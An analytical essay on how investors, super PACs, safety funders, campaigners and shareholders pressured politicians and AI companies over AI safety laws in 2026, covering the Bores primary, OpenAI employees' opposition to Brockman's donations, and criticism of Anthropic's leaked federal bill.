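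These figures rule out a large boycott but not a small one. If 200 startups that each spent $500,000 a year on Claude had left in protest, Anthropic would have lost $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of its revenue, which is too little to see in its accounts.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November, which would take them from the offering price of $83 to about $97. Buyers knew, or could easily have learned, that Amodei, the company's chief executive, wanted governments to slow down its most important product. They evidently did not think this made the shares a bad investment. Some may have doubted that any government would act. Others may have agreed with Anthropic's critics that strict rules would protect the largest developers, in which case Amodei's proposals would have been a reason to buy.

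The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms stood to make at least ten times their investment. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a firm with a tenfold gain must have bought its shares at an average valuation of $150 billion or less. Anthropic was already worth $380 billion early in 2026, so these firms made most of their investment before the Pentagon dispute and well before Amodei's essay on pacing. They profited from a company that supported AI safety laws, but their returns don't show whether they would now invest in a small startup with the same positions.

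## Election money and dissent inside venture firms and OpenAI

Investors who oppose AI regulation have also spent heavily on US elections. Their best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety law, ran for Congress and lost his primary in June 2026. Critics, including former Andreessen Horowitz partner John O'Farrell, describe this spending as a way to frighten other politicians who favor rules for AI. OpenAI employees also objected, because the company's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors.

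### How an attack on one candidate can deter others

Campaign advertisements are usually meant to change who wins a particular race. They can also affect politicians in other races, who may see a colleague attacked over a position and decide not to take it themselves.

Suppose a state legislator is running for Congress and has a 60% chance of winning her primary. She is thinking of sponsoring an AI testing law. She believes that $6 million of attack ads would cut her chance to 45%, but puts the risk of such an attack at only 20%. If she sponsors the law, her overall chance is

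0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%.

Suppose a super PAC then spends $6 million against another legislator who sponsored a similar law. If the first legislator now puts her own risk of being targeted at 70%, her chance of winning falls to 49.5%. Sponsoring the law would lower that chance by more than ten points instead of three, even though nobody has spent money in her district.

Her risk also depends on how many other legislators sponsor testing laws. A group with $60 million can afford ten attacks of this size. If 100 legislators sponsor such laws, each has a 10% risk of being attacked and loses 1.5 points on average. If only ten do, the group can attack them all, and each loses 15 points. Every legislator therefore has a reason to wait for others to act first, much like the founders in Granovetter's threshold model.

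The attacks could deter other politicians even if they had no effect on the original race, as long as those politicians believed they had. But politicians might draw the opposite lesson if the target won, or if the attacks brought the target donations from people who disliked the attackers.

### The crypto industry's example

Ben Horowitz announced in December 2023 that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would support political candidates for the first time. Axios quoted him as writing of politicians, "If they want to choke off important technologies, we are against them." In the firm's *Politics and the Future*, he argued that good rules had helped the internet grow and misguided ones had held back nuclear power. He also wrote that the biggest technology companies already had plenty of influence in Washington and used it to protect their monopolies, so startups needed their own voice.

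The firm's founders first did this on a large scale with cryptocurrency. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by crypto companies and investors, raised $260 million for the 2024 elections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*. The pro-Israel group AIPAC, which the article describes as far more effective than any other single-issue group, raised $87 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $70 million to Fairshake and similar groups, by the Brennan Center's count. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) cited a finding that the crypto industry accounted for almost half of all corporate donations to political committees in that cycle.

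Most interest groups give to candidates who are sure to win, and to both sides in close races, so that they have access to whoever takes office. Fairshake did this too, but it also copied AIPAC's practice of spending very large sums against a few opponents.

One of these was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California and a critic of crypto, who was running for the Senate. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Influence Game* (2024) describes how she learned, three weeks before the primary, that Fairshake was about to spend roughly $10 million against her. She had spent years raising $30 million for her whole campaign, and she did not know what Fairshake was. The advertisements accused her of mistreating her staff and did not mention crypto, which hardly any voters cared about. She came third in the primary, and only the top two candidates advanced to the general election.

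A person familiar with Fairshake told Duhigg, who wrote the article, that the group would help politicians who supported crypto and go after those who opposed it. An unnamed political operative thought Porter was a perfect target because attacking her showed that even slight criticism of the industry could end a career. The operative may have been describing Fairshake's reputation rather than its plans, but a reputation is enough to deter people.

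Astral Codex Ten concedes that Porter might have lost anyway. Fairshake's candidates won 85% of their primaries, but a group that backs many safe incumbents will win often even if its ads change no votes. In May 2024 the House passed a bill the industry wanted, with support from both parties. Some members may have feared Fairshake, and others may have thought the existing rules were bad. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer owns cryptocurrency, called President Biden's crypto policy arbitrary and said it had harmed useful businesses.

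### Leading the Future

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly Democrats and Republicans in national and state races and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the AI industry. The network deliberately resembled Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also a Fairshake strategist. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) noted the similarity on the day of the launch.

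Andreessen and Horowitz pledged $50 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, pledged another $50 million. Smaller supporters included the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The super PAC and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to Federal Election Commission filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By then, Andreessen and Horowitz had paid $12.5 million each and the Brockmans $25 million, so these four people had supplied about 98% of the money.

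The two investors gave another $25 million in early 2026, leaving the group with over $51 million in hand, as Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported in April. Higher figures have also circulated, including Astral Codex Ten's $200 million, which was about twice what the group itself had announced.

Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent more than $18 million on campaign advertisements by June 2026, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. One affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, so the filings don't show everything the network spent.

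By May 2026, Andreessen Horowitz had given $115.5 million to political committees in that election cycle and was on course to be the biggest donor of the midterms, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. According to a Times report quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, $47.5 million had gone to the crypto super PAC Fairshake since the 2024 election and $50 million to the AI super PAC Leading the Future. The firm and its founders had also given $12 million to President Trump's super PAC. Less than half of the total was therefore for AI, and a politician who supported an AI law but also wanted strict rules for crypto could have faced opposition from two well-funded groups.

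### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly. The bill required AI developers to write safety plans to stop their systems from enabling threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had support from both parties, but Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a lobbying campaign to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, opposed the bill too. The firm has long argued that startups can't cope with a different AI law in every state.

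Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025. It is a modest safety measure, similar to California's SB 53, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

By then, Bores had announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. The day he announced, Astral Codex Ten called him a likely target for Leading the Future and asked its readers to give him money. It noted that a donor can give a candidate only about $7,000 directly, while a billionaire can give a super PAC unlimited amounts. A thousand supporters giving the maximum could raise about $7 million. It also predicted that Leading the Future's advertisements would attack candidates without mentioning AI.

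Leading the Future had run $6 million of advertisements against Bores by 11 June 2026, and they made little mention of AI, according to O'Farrell (2026), in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. That was about a third of the network's total advertising spending. In one of the advertisements, an affiliate claimed in January that Bores had made his money developing technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. Bores, who had once worked at Palantir, said the claim was false. Palantir supplies the agency, and Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded the company.

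Public First Action, a group founded to counter Leading the Future and whose backers included Anthropic executives, spent more than $3 million to support Bores. It and three other committees brought the total on his side to $6 million, about the same as the other side's spending before the vote.

Bores lost the primary that month. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, counted this as a success for Leading the Future. But Bores ran in a crowded field with as much outside money behind him as against him, so his defeat is weak evidence that the advertisements worked. Other legislators may also have noticed that sponsoring the law brought him $6 million in support. The next sponsor might not get similar support, because Public First Action would have to decide that her race was worth funding too.

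Leading the Future had by then endorsed the RAISE Act, Transformer reported. This is hard to reconcile with spending millions of dollars against Bores, the law's sponsor. In 2025 the group and Build American AI had run a $10 million campaign asking Congress to override state AI laws. They may have come to accept this law but still feared what Bores would propose in Congress. They may also have been following OpenAI, which had recently suggested that the laws of New York, California and Illinois could become a model for a national one. The endorsement made it hard for the group to argue that Bores deserved to lose because the RAISE Act was a bad law.

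Defenders of this kind of spending could say that trade unions and other interest groups do the same, that super PACs have to name their donors, and that voters still decide. The defense would be stronger if the advertisements had been about AI instead of immigration enforcement, because voters could then have judged the disagreement that led to the attack.

### Did other politicians back down?

Politicians of both parties kept supporting AI rules in 2026, despite the election money. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, an AI safety bill that OpenAI endorsed. Some Republican candidates broke with President Trump to ask for stricter safeguards, according to Yildirim. In September about 100 Democratic campaign staff signed an open letter urging their party's leaders to reject money from Leading the Future.

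The crypto industry had an easier task because few voters cared about its policies. Porter would have gained little by telling Californians that crypto investors were paying for the advertisements against her. But many voters already distrust the AI industry and dislike its data centers, so a candidate attacked with AI money can use the attack to raise funds and win sympathy. Yildirim said that by October any association with Leading the Future was almost poisonous for candidates, which would also make the group's support less valuable to the candidates it backs.

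However, these examples only include people who spoke up. They would not include a legislator who quietly decided against sponsoring a bill after watching the Bores race. The group's win rate in the November 2026 elections would not reveal her either, and like Fairshake's 85%, it would depend on how many safe candidates the group chose to back. It would be more useful to compare legislators who were about to face a difficult primary with those who were not. If only the legislators facing difficult primaries sponsored fewer AI bills after January 2026, fear of the advertisements would be a likely explanation.

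### O'Farrell's objection

Andreessen Horowitz hired O'Farrell in 2010 as its first general partner from outside the firm. He resigned in May 2025, three months before Leading the Future launched. His essay, published in The New York Times on 11 June 2026, gives no reason for his departure, so it would be wrong to call it a protest.

O'Farrell accepts that bad regulation could cripple AI and that some politicians have tried to regulate technology without understanding it. But he thinks Leading the Future exists "to intimidate politicians" who take too close an interest in governing AI, and that it has made no real case for a policy of its own. He thinks the campaign against Bores will deter other legislators from taking up the subject.

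He also thinks the strategy will fail. Many Americans believe that the wealthy have rigged the political system, and many are worried about AI, so he expects candidates who take the industry's money to look bought. He would rather the money went to courses that teach legislators about AI, experiments in improving public services, and research on sharing the economic gains. He understood why Public First Action, on the other side, had spent money on Bores, but he did not support the decision because he considers political spending on this scale toxic whoever does it.

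O'Farrell is still invested in Andreessen Horowitz's funds, including large positions in AI and crypto. He will profit if the firm's political spending makes those investments more valuable, so self-interest is a poor explanation for his criticism. He isn't a detached observer, though. He disclosed that people who want to expose the AI lobby's spending had approached him and that he might give them money. He had also supported Anthropic in court that spring in its case against the Pentagon.

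Horowitz's 2023 post answers part of the criticism. If the largest companies already have lobbyists, startups and their investors can reasonably say they need political influence too. But this argument is weaker for Leading the Future than it would be for a group funded only by startups and venture firms. Nearly half of the money Leading the Future raised in 2025 came from the president of OpenAI and his wife, and OpenAI is one of the companies that startups might need protection from. The argument also doesn't address O'Farrell's complaint about the advertisements' content.

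O'Farrell accuses his former colleagues of intimidating politicians, but not of threatening founders over AI laws or retaliating against him or any other partner. He worked at the firm for about 15 years and was willing to criticize it in a national newspaper, so the omission is modest evidence that he did not know of such threats, at least before he left.

### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and the same again in 2026. In February 2026 it told The New York Times to expect the second payment by the end of March, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. The money had not come by the end of June. What happened inside OpenAI in the meantime became public in stages:

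- **May 2026:** At a tense meeting, employees press Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the super PAC. In an interview that month, Brockman says he doesn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions.
- **1 June:** The company publishes OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It states that OpenAI has not donated to any super PAC and that no outside political group represents its views.
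- **About 11 June:** Brockman tells employees on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, that he and his wife have "no plans to donate more at this time".
- **July:** Seven employees are reported to have given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favor tighter safety rules.
- **30 September:** The New York Times reports Brockman's message.

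In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to describe the dispute. Guardrails Alliance said pressure from both inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind. Yildirim put more weight on the public's hostility to the group. Representatives of the Brockmans and of Leading the Future declined to comment.

Brockman's message supports the first explanation. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He did not tell his colleagues he had changed his mind about AI regulation, and the words "at this time" left him free to give again.

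But the second payment was already late before the May meeting. Employees may have complained earlier, or Brockman may have had his own doubts about how the group was spending his money. He may also have worried about being at odds with his company. That spring OpenAI had dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, after employees said they were disappointed, and had endorsed the stronger SB 315 instead. "Forced" is therefore probably too strong. The employees could not stop Brockman from spending his own money, but they could make it awkward for him at work.

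They had already won a public statement from the company. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, was pleased that employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. People in AI policy also believe that he picked Vlasto to help run it, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, but OpenAI and Leading the Future both said that the company had never given the network any money. Both accounts could be true. Leamer also said that Leading the Future pays for his group, so he may have said "OpenAI" when referring to money from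 its president.

The July donations were much smaller than Brockman's. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported $215,000, less than 1% of the $25 million he decided not to give. In August, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) also described OpenAI employees' donations as closer to Anthropic's side than to Brockman's. The employees had influence over him because he worked with them every day, and an outsider giving the same amount would have had almost none.

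Leading the Future had already received $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, so the loss did not cripple the group, but it did make the group more dependent on the two investors. They gave twice as much as the Brockmans, who would have matched them if they had paid in full.

### Why they could object

O'Farrell's example shows little about how freely people inside the firm can disagree, because he spoke a year after leaving it and late in a long career. He no longer needed his partners to approve his deals or offer him a share in their next fund, and a venture firm can't normally cancel a former partner's existing investments because of a newspaper article. A current partner who published the same essay would have to keep working with Andreessen and Horowitz, who had given the money themselves. O'Farrell may have kept quiet about some of his views until he left, but he could not have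 criticized Leading the Future before August 2025, because it did not exist.

OpenAI's employees objected while they still worked there. There were enough of them to confront an executive together, and like the researchers who backed SB 1047, they could easily have found other jobs. It also helped them that Brockman, OpenAI's president, insisted his donations were personal. In a June statement about the donations, OpenAI repeated this and added that all employees were free to take part in politics in a personal capacity. That rule also protected employees who gave money to the other side.

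Their freedom to disagree had limits. Wolfe and Jain used their names to praise a company statement, which is safer than criticizing the company's president, and the employee who told Transformer about the May meeting stayed anonymous. Still, disagreeing at OpenAI seems to have become somewhat easier. Until 2024, its exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they criticized the company, and in October 2025 one of its executives thought a mild comment about the subpoenas might endanger his career.

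O'Farrell no longer needed investors' approval, but a founder who is about to raise money still does, and usually has to face them alone.

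## Pressure from safety funders, campaigners and shareholders

Investors accused of punishing safety supporters can fairly ask whether the other side behaves any better, since nonprofits that campaign for AI safety laws also depend on wealthy donors. In 2026 campaigners organized a boycott of OpenAI, New York City's comptroller asked Anthropic to postpone its stock-market listing, and safety advocates attacked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. These actions were public, and neither company suffered much visible harm. Any pressure that donors put on the groups they fund would be harder to see.

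### One very large donor

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The article calls him the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, make most of their grants on the advice of Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

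Other donors include Elon Musk. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that lobbies for AI safety rules, according to *Is any AI safe from your boycott?*, an article in Felix, Imperial College London's student newspaper. But a group that wants to criticize Anthropic can't rely on its funding, so some nonprofits have fewer possible funders than a list of donors would suggest.

Each funder has more power when there are few of them. Suppose a nonprofit can apply to three large grantmakers, and each independently has a 40% chance of saying yes. The chance that all three refuse is 0.6³, or 22%. If the nonprofit publishes something that makes one of them rule it out, the chance that the other two also refuse is 0.6², or 36%. Offending one grantmaker therefore raises the risk of getting no grant by 14 percentage points, about the same increase in risk as the founder in the earlier example faced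 when four of her twelve venture firms ruled her out.

A grantmaker loses less than a venture firm does by holding a grudge, because it can give the money to someone else.

Foundations exist to promote particular goals. A donor who thinks AI is dangerous has no duty to fund research arguing that it isn't, and turning down such a proposal is not retaliation. A clearer case of retaliation would be a foundation that praised a group's work and then stopped funding the group because it disagreed with the foundation about something else, such as open-weight models.

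In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of how academics study existential risk. Cremer wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in disagreements over the paper, including disagreements about whether funders linked to effective altruism would stop supporting them and their institutions. This shows that people around them thought they could lose funding, but not that any funder withdrew it. The paper was also not about AI laws.

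Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz criticizes Anthropic himself, so a grantee who argued for faster AI development would be a better test of how much disagreement he tolerates than one who criticized the company. Even so, a grantee might conclude from his investment that criticizing Anthropic was risky.

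### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT campaign urged people to stop using OpenAI's ChatGPT. Felix reported in April 2026 that the campaign had been growing since reports that the US immigration agency ICE was using the chatbot in its deportation campaign. The organizers also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to MAGA Inc., President Trump's main fundraising group. This donation was separate from his funding of Leading the Future. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon then drew more criticism, because critics feared it would lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

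This was a boycott call, and a much more organized one than the remarks about the 2023 pledge. It was also partly a response to a political donation, so people who object to investors punishing founders for their politics should be uncomfortable with at least part of it. But it was not mainly a campaign about AI safety laws. Someone who wanted no AI laws could have joined because of the deportations, and a supporter of SB 53 who voted for Trump might have stayed away.

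The campaign estimated that 4 million people had "taken action as part of the boycott", though taking action did not necessarily mean canceling a subscription. OpenAI would have lost $4 million a month if one in twenty of those people had canceled a $20 monthly subscription, and $80 million a month if all of them had.

Claude's rise to the top of Apple's App Store is better evidence that people were trying an alternative. However, the ranking measures new downloads, and many people who installed Claude may have kept ChatGPT. They may also have heard about Claude from news of Anthropic's refusal, without hearing of QuitGPT. In a Felix poll of its Instagram followers, two-thirds of respondents said the Pentagon deal had pushed them to leave ChatGPT, but people who had left were probably more likely to respond.

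Altman quickly amended OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon to add safeguards, and admitted to employees that the episode had made the company look "opportunistic and sloppy". The boycott may have contributed to the amendment, but OpenAI was also facing criticism from many people who were not involved in the boycott.

### Two shareholders and the Anthropic listing

Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, oversees pension funds for teachers, police officers, firefighters and other city workers. In mid-October 2026 he wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its listing. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that he wanted the company to first resolve concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. *Anthropic IPO丨紐約市主計長促其暫停推進* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, added that Anthropic had raised these concerns itself.

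Levine also gave a financial reason, warning that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage the share price, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). A comptroller has good reason to consider such losses because the pension system pays benefits to more than 750,000 people.

In a February interview, *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026), he said he would use the city's pension assets to press American companies on subjects including climate and human rights. In May he joined New York State's comptroller and the head of California's public pension fund in objecting to plans for how SpaceX would be governed after its own listing (Office of the NYC Comptroller, 2026). Anthropic was therefore one of several companies he had pressed that year, and most of the others had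 nothing to do with AI safety laws.

His leverage over Anthropic was small. The city's existing stake was worth less than $10 million, or about 0.003% of its $330 billion in pension assets. If the funds had planned to put 0.1% of their assets, or $330 million, into the offering and then refused, they would have withheld 0.4% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised. He would have needed many other large investors to join him. 信報 does not describe his letter as threatening to refuse the shares.

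Anthropic responded by contacting Levine, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). On 15 October, the same week as the letter, it announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get "employee-level access" to assess the risks of Anthropic's models. This carried out a promise from September, so the letter probably didn't cause it.

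He repeated his warning on 2 November and also complained about weak shareholder rights, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). Anthropic still listed on 19 November, in line with the mid-month plan Bloomberg had reported. It also raised $26 billion in a separate private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

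Moskovitz had been closer to the company than Levine, having attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. On the day of the listing he told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow AI development. He did not ask Anthropic to delay its listing in that statement.

Giving away the shares also took away some of the influence he might have had. An investor can threaten to sell or vote against management, but by November a nonprofit owned his stake. Like Levine, he could then pressure the company mostly by embarrassing it.

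### Former allies and the leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model only if it persuaded a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The threatened harm would have to be as large as in SB 53 and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

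Outside evaluators would check the models, and developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws, including those on public disclosure and incident reporting.

Many safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July, to Anthropic's draft. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that the draft set no standards for evaluators and made models much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had fought OpenAI's subpoena a year earlier, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

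Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few offices that had asked, and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to narrow the part overriding state laws. He said the government needed to act fast to block models in an emergency, but that such a large power also needed protection against abuse. He was also willing to reconsider how large the threatened harm had to be.

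Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a court involved, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in one evening that June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted and rejected Cimino's answer. He agreed that officials might abuse the power to take models down, but argued that some AI accidents could be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to act first and argue later. He thought Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first.

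David Sacks made a similar accusation in 2025, but he thought Anthropic wanted strict rules to hurt its competitors, while Mowshowitz thought it wanted weak ones to protect itself. Mowshowitz (2026) was more measured a week later in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He called the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but was not sure it was better than passing nothing.

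Amodei replied to Calvin that month. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he defended Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", which means showing that a careful AI company can also succeed commercially. He said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Those decisions suggest that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't show whether its bill made dangerous models too hard to block.

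The argument resumed in December, when Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws but that people should now judge them by what they did. Amodei answered with a post of more than 2,200 words. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, summarized the post. Amodei said he had personally written several alternative versions of SB 1047's structure in 2024 and called the governor about the bill. Since then, he wrote, Anthropic had pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in five other states and helped pass one in Illinois. He took responsibility for mistakes in the leaked federal draft but admitted he had never read it because, he said, it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill.

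The post was meant to reassure safety advocates, but it angered people on the other side. One critic asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American laws. Others accused him of trying to suppress open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. A founder who supports a modest safety measure could likewise hear from her investors that it is too strict and from safety advocates that it is too weak.

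Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement, which goes far beyond a testing law. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its original vision.

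These attacks were at least as harsh as anything investors had written about Anthropic, but they were only public criticism, and most of the critics had no money or business to withdraw. They still won a concession from Anthropic, which told lawmakers within four days of the leak that it would rewrite part of the draft.

### How far the comparison goes

| | Opponents of AI rules | Safety funders, campaigners and shareholders |
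|---|---|---|
| Money | Andreessen Horowitz gave $115.5 million to political committees by May 2026, less than half of it for AI | Anthropic gave $20 million to one lobbying group; Moskovitz's former stake is worth billions, but its new owner is unnamed |
| Independent funders | Hundreds of venture firms, though a founder may know only a dozen that suit her | One donor larger than all others, and a few smaller ones |
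| Openness | Open in posts and most election spending; private in any funding threats | Open in the boycott, the comptroller's letter and the attacks on Anthropic; private in decisions about grants |
| What targets lost | Dan Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares; Alex Bores lost a primary in which both sides spent heavily | OpenAI lost an unknown number of users; Anthropic listed on time |

Safety funders and venture firms are most alike in their private dealings with the people they fund. A foundation can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason, just as a venture firm can decline to invest again. If founders stay quiet because they need investors, some grantees probably stay quiet because they need grants, and perhaps more of them do, since they have fewer other funders to turn to.

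The public campaigns of 2026 against OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor comparison for the alleged pressure on startups, because the two companies could ignore them without serious harm. The campaigns also focused largely on the companies' actions, such as working with the Pentagon or selling shares, although Anthropic's critics attacked its policy positions too.

Levine's financial argument is harder to distinguish from one an investor might make. A venture capitalist could refuse to fund a founder who backs an AI law and say that the law would make her company less valuable. That might be an honest judgment about risk or an excuse for punishing her. Levine stated his reasons openly, so Anthropic could answer them and the city's pensioners could decide whether they agreed. A founder can't respond to an investor's reasons if he stops returning her calls without giving any.
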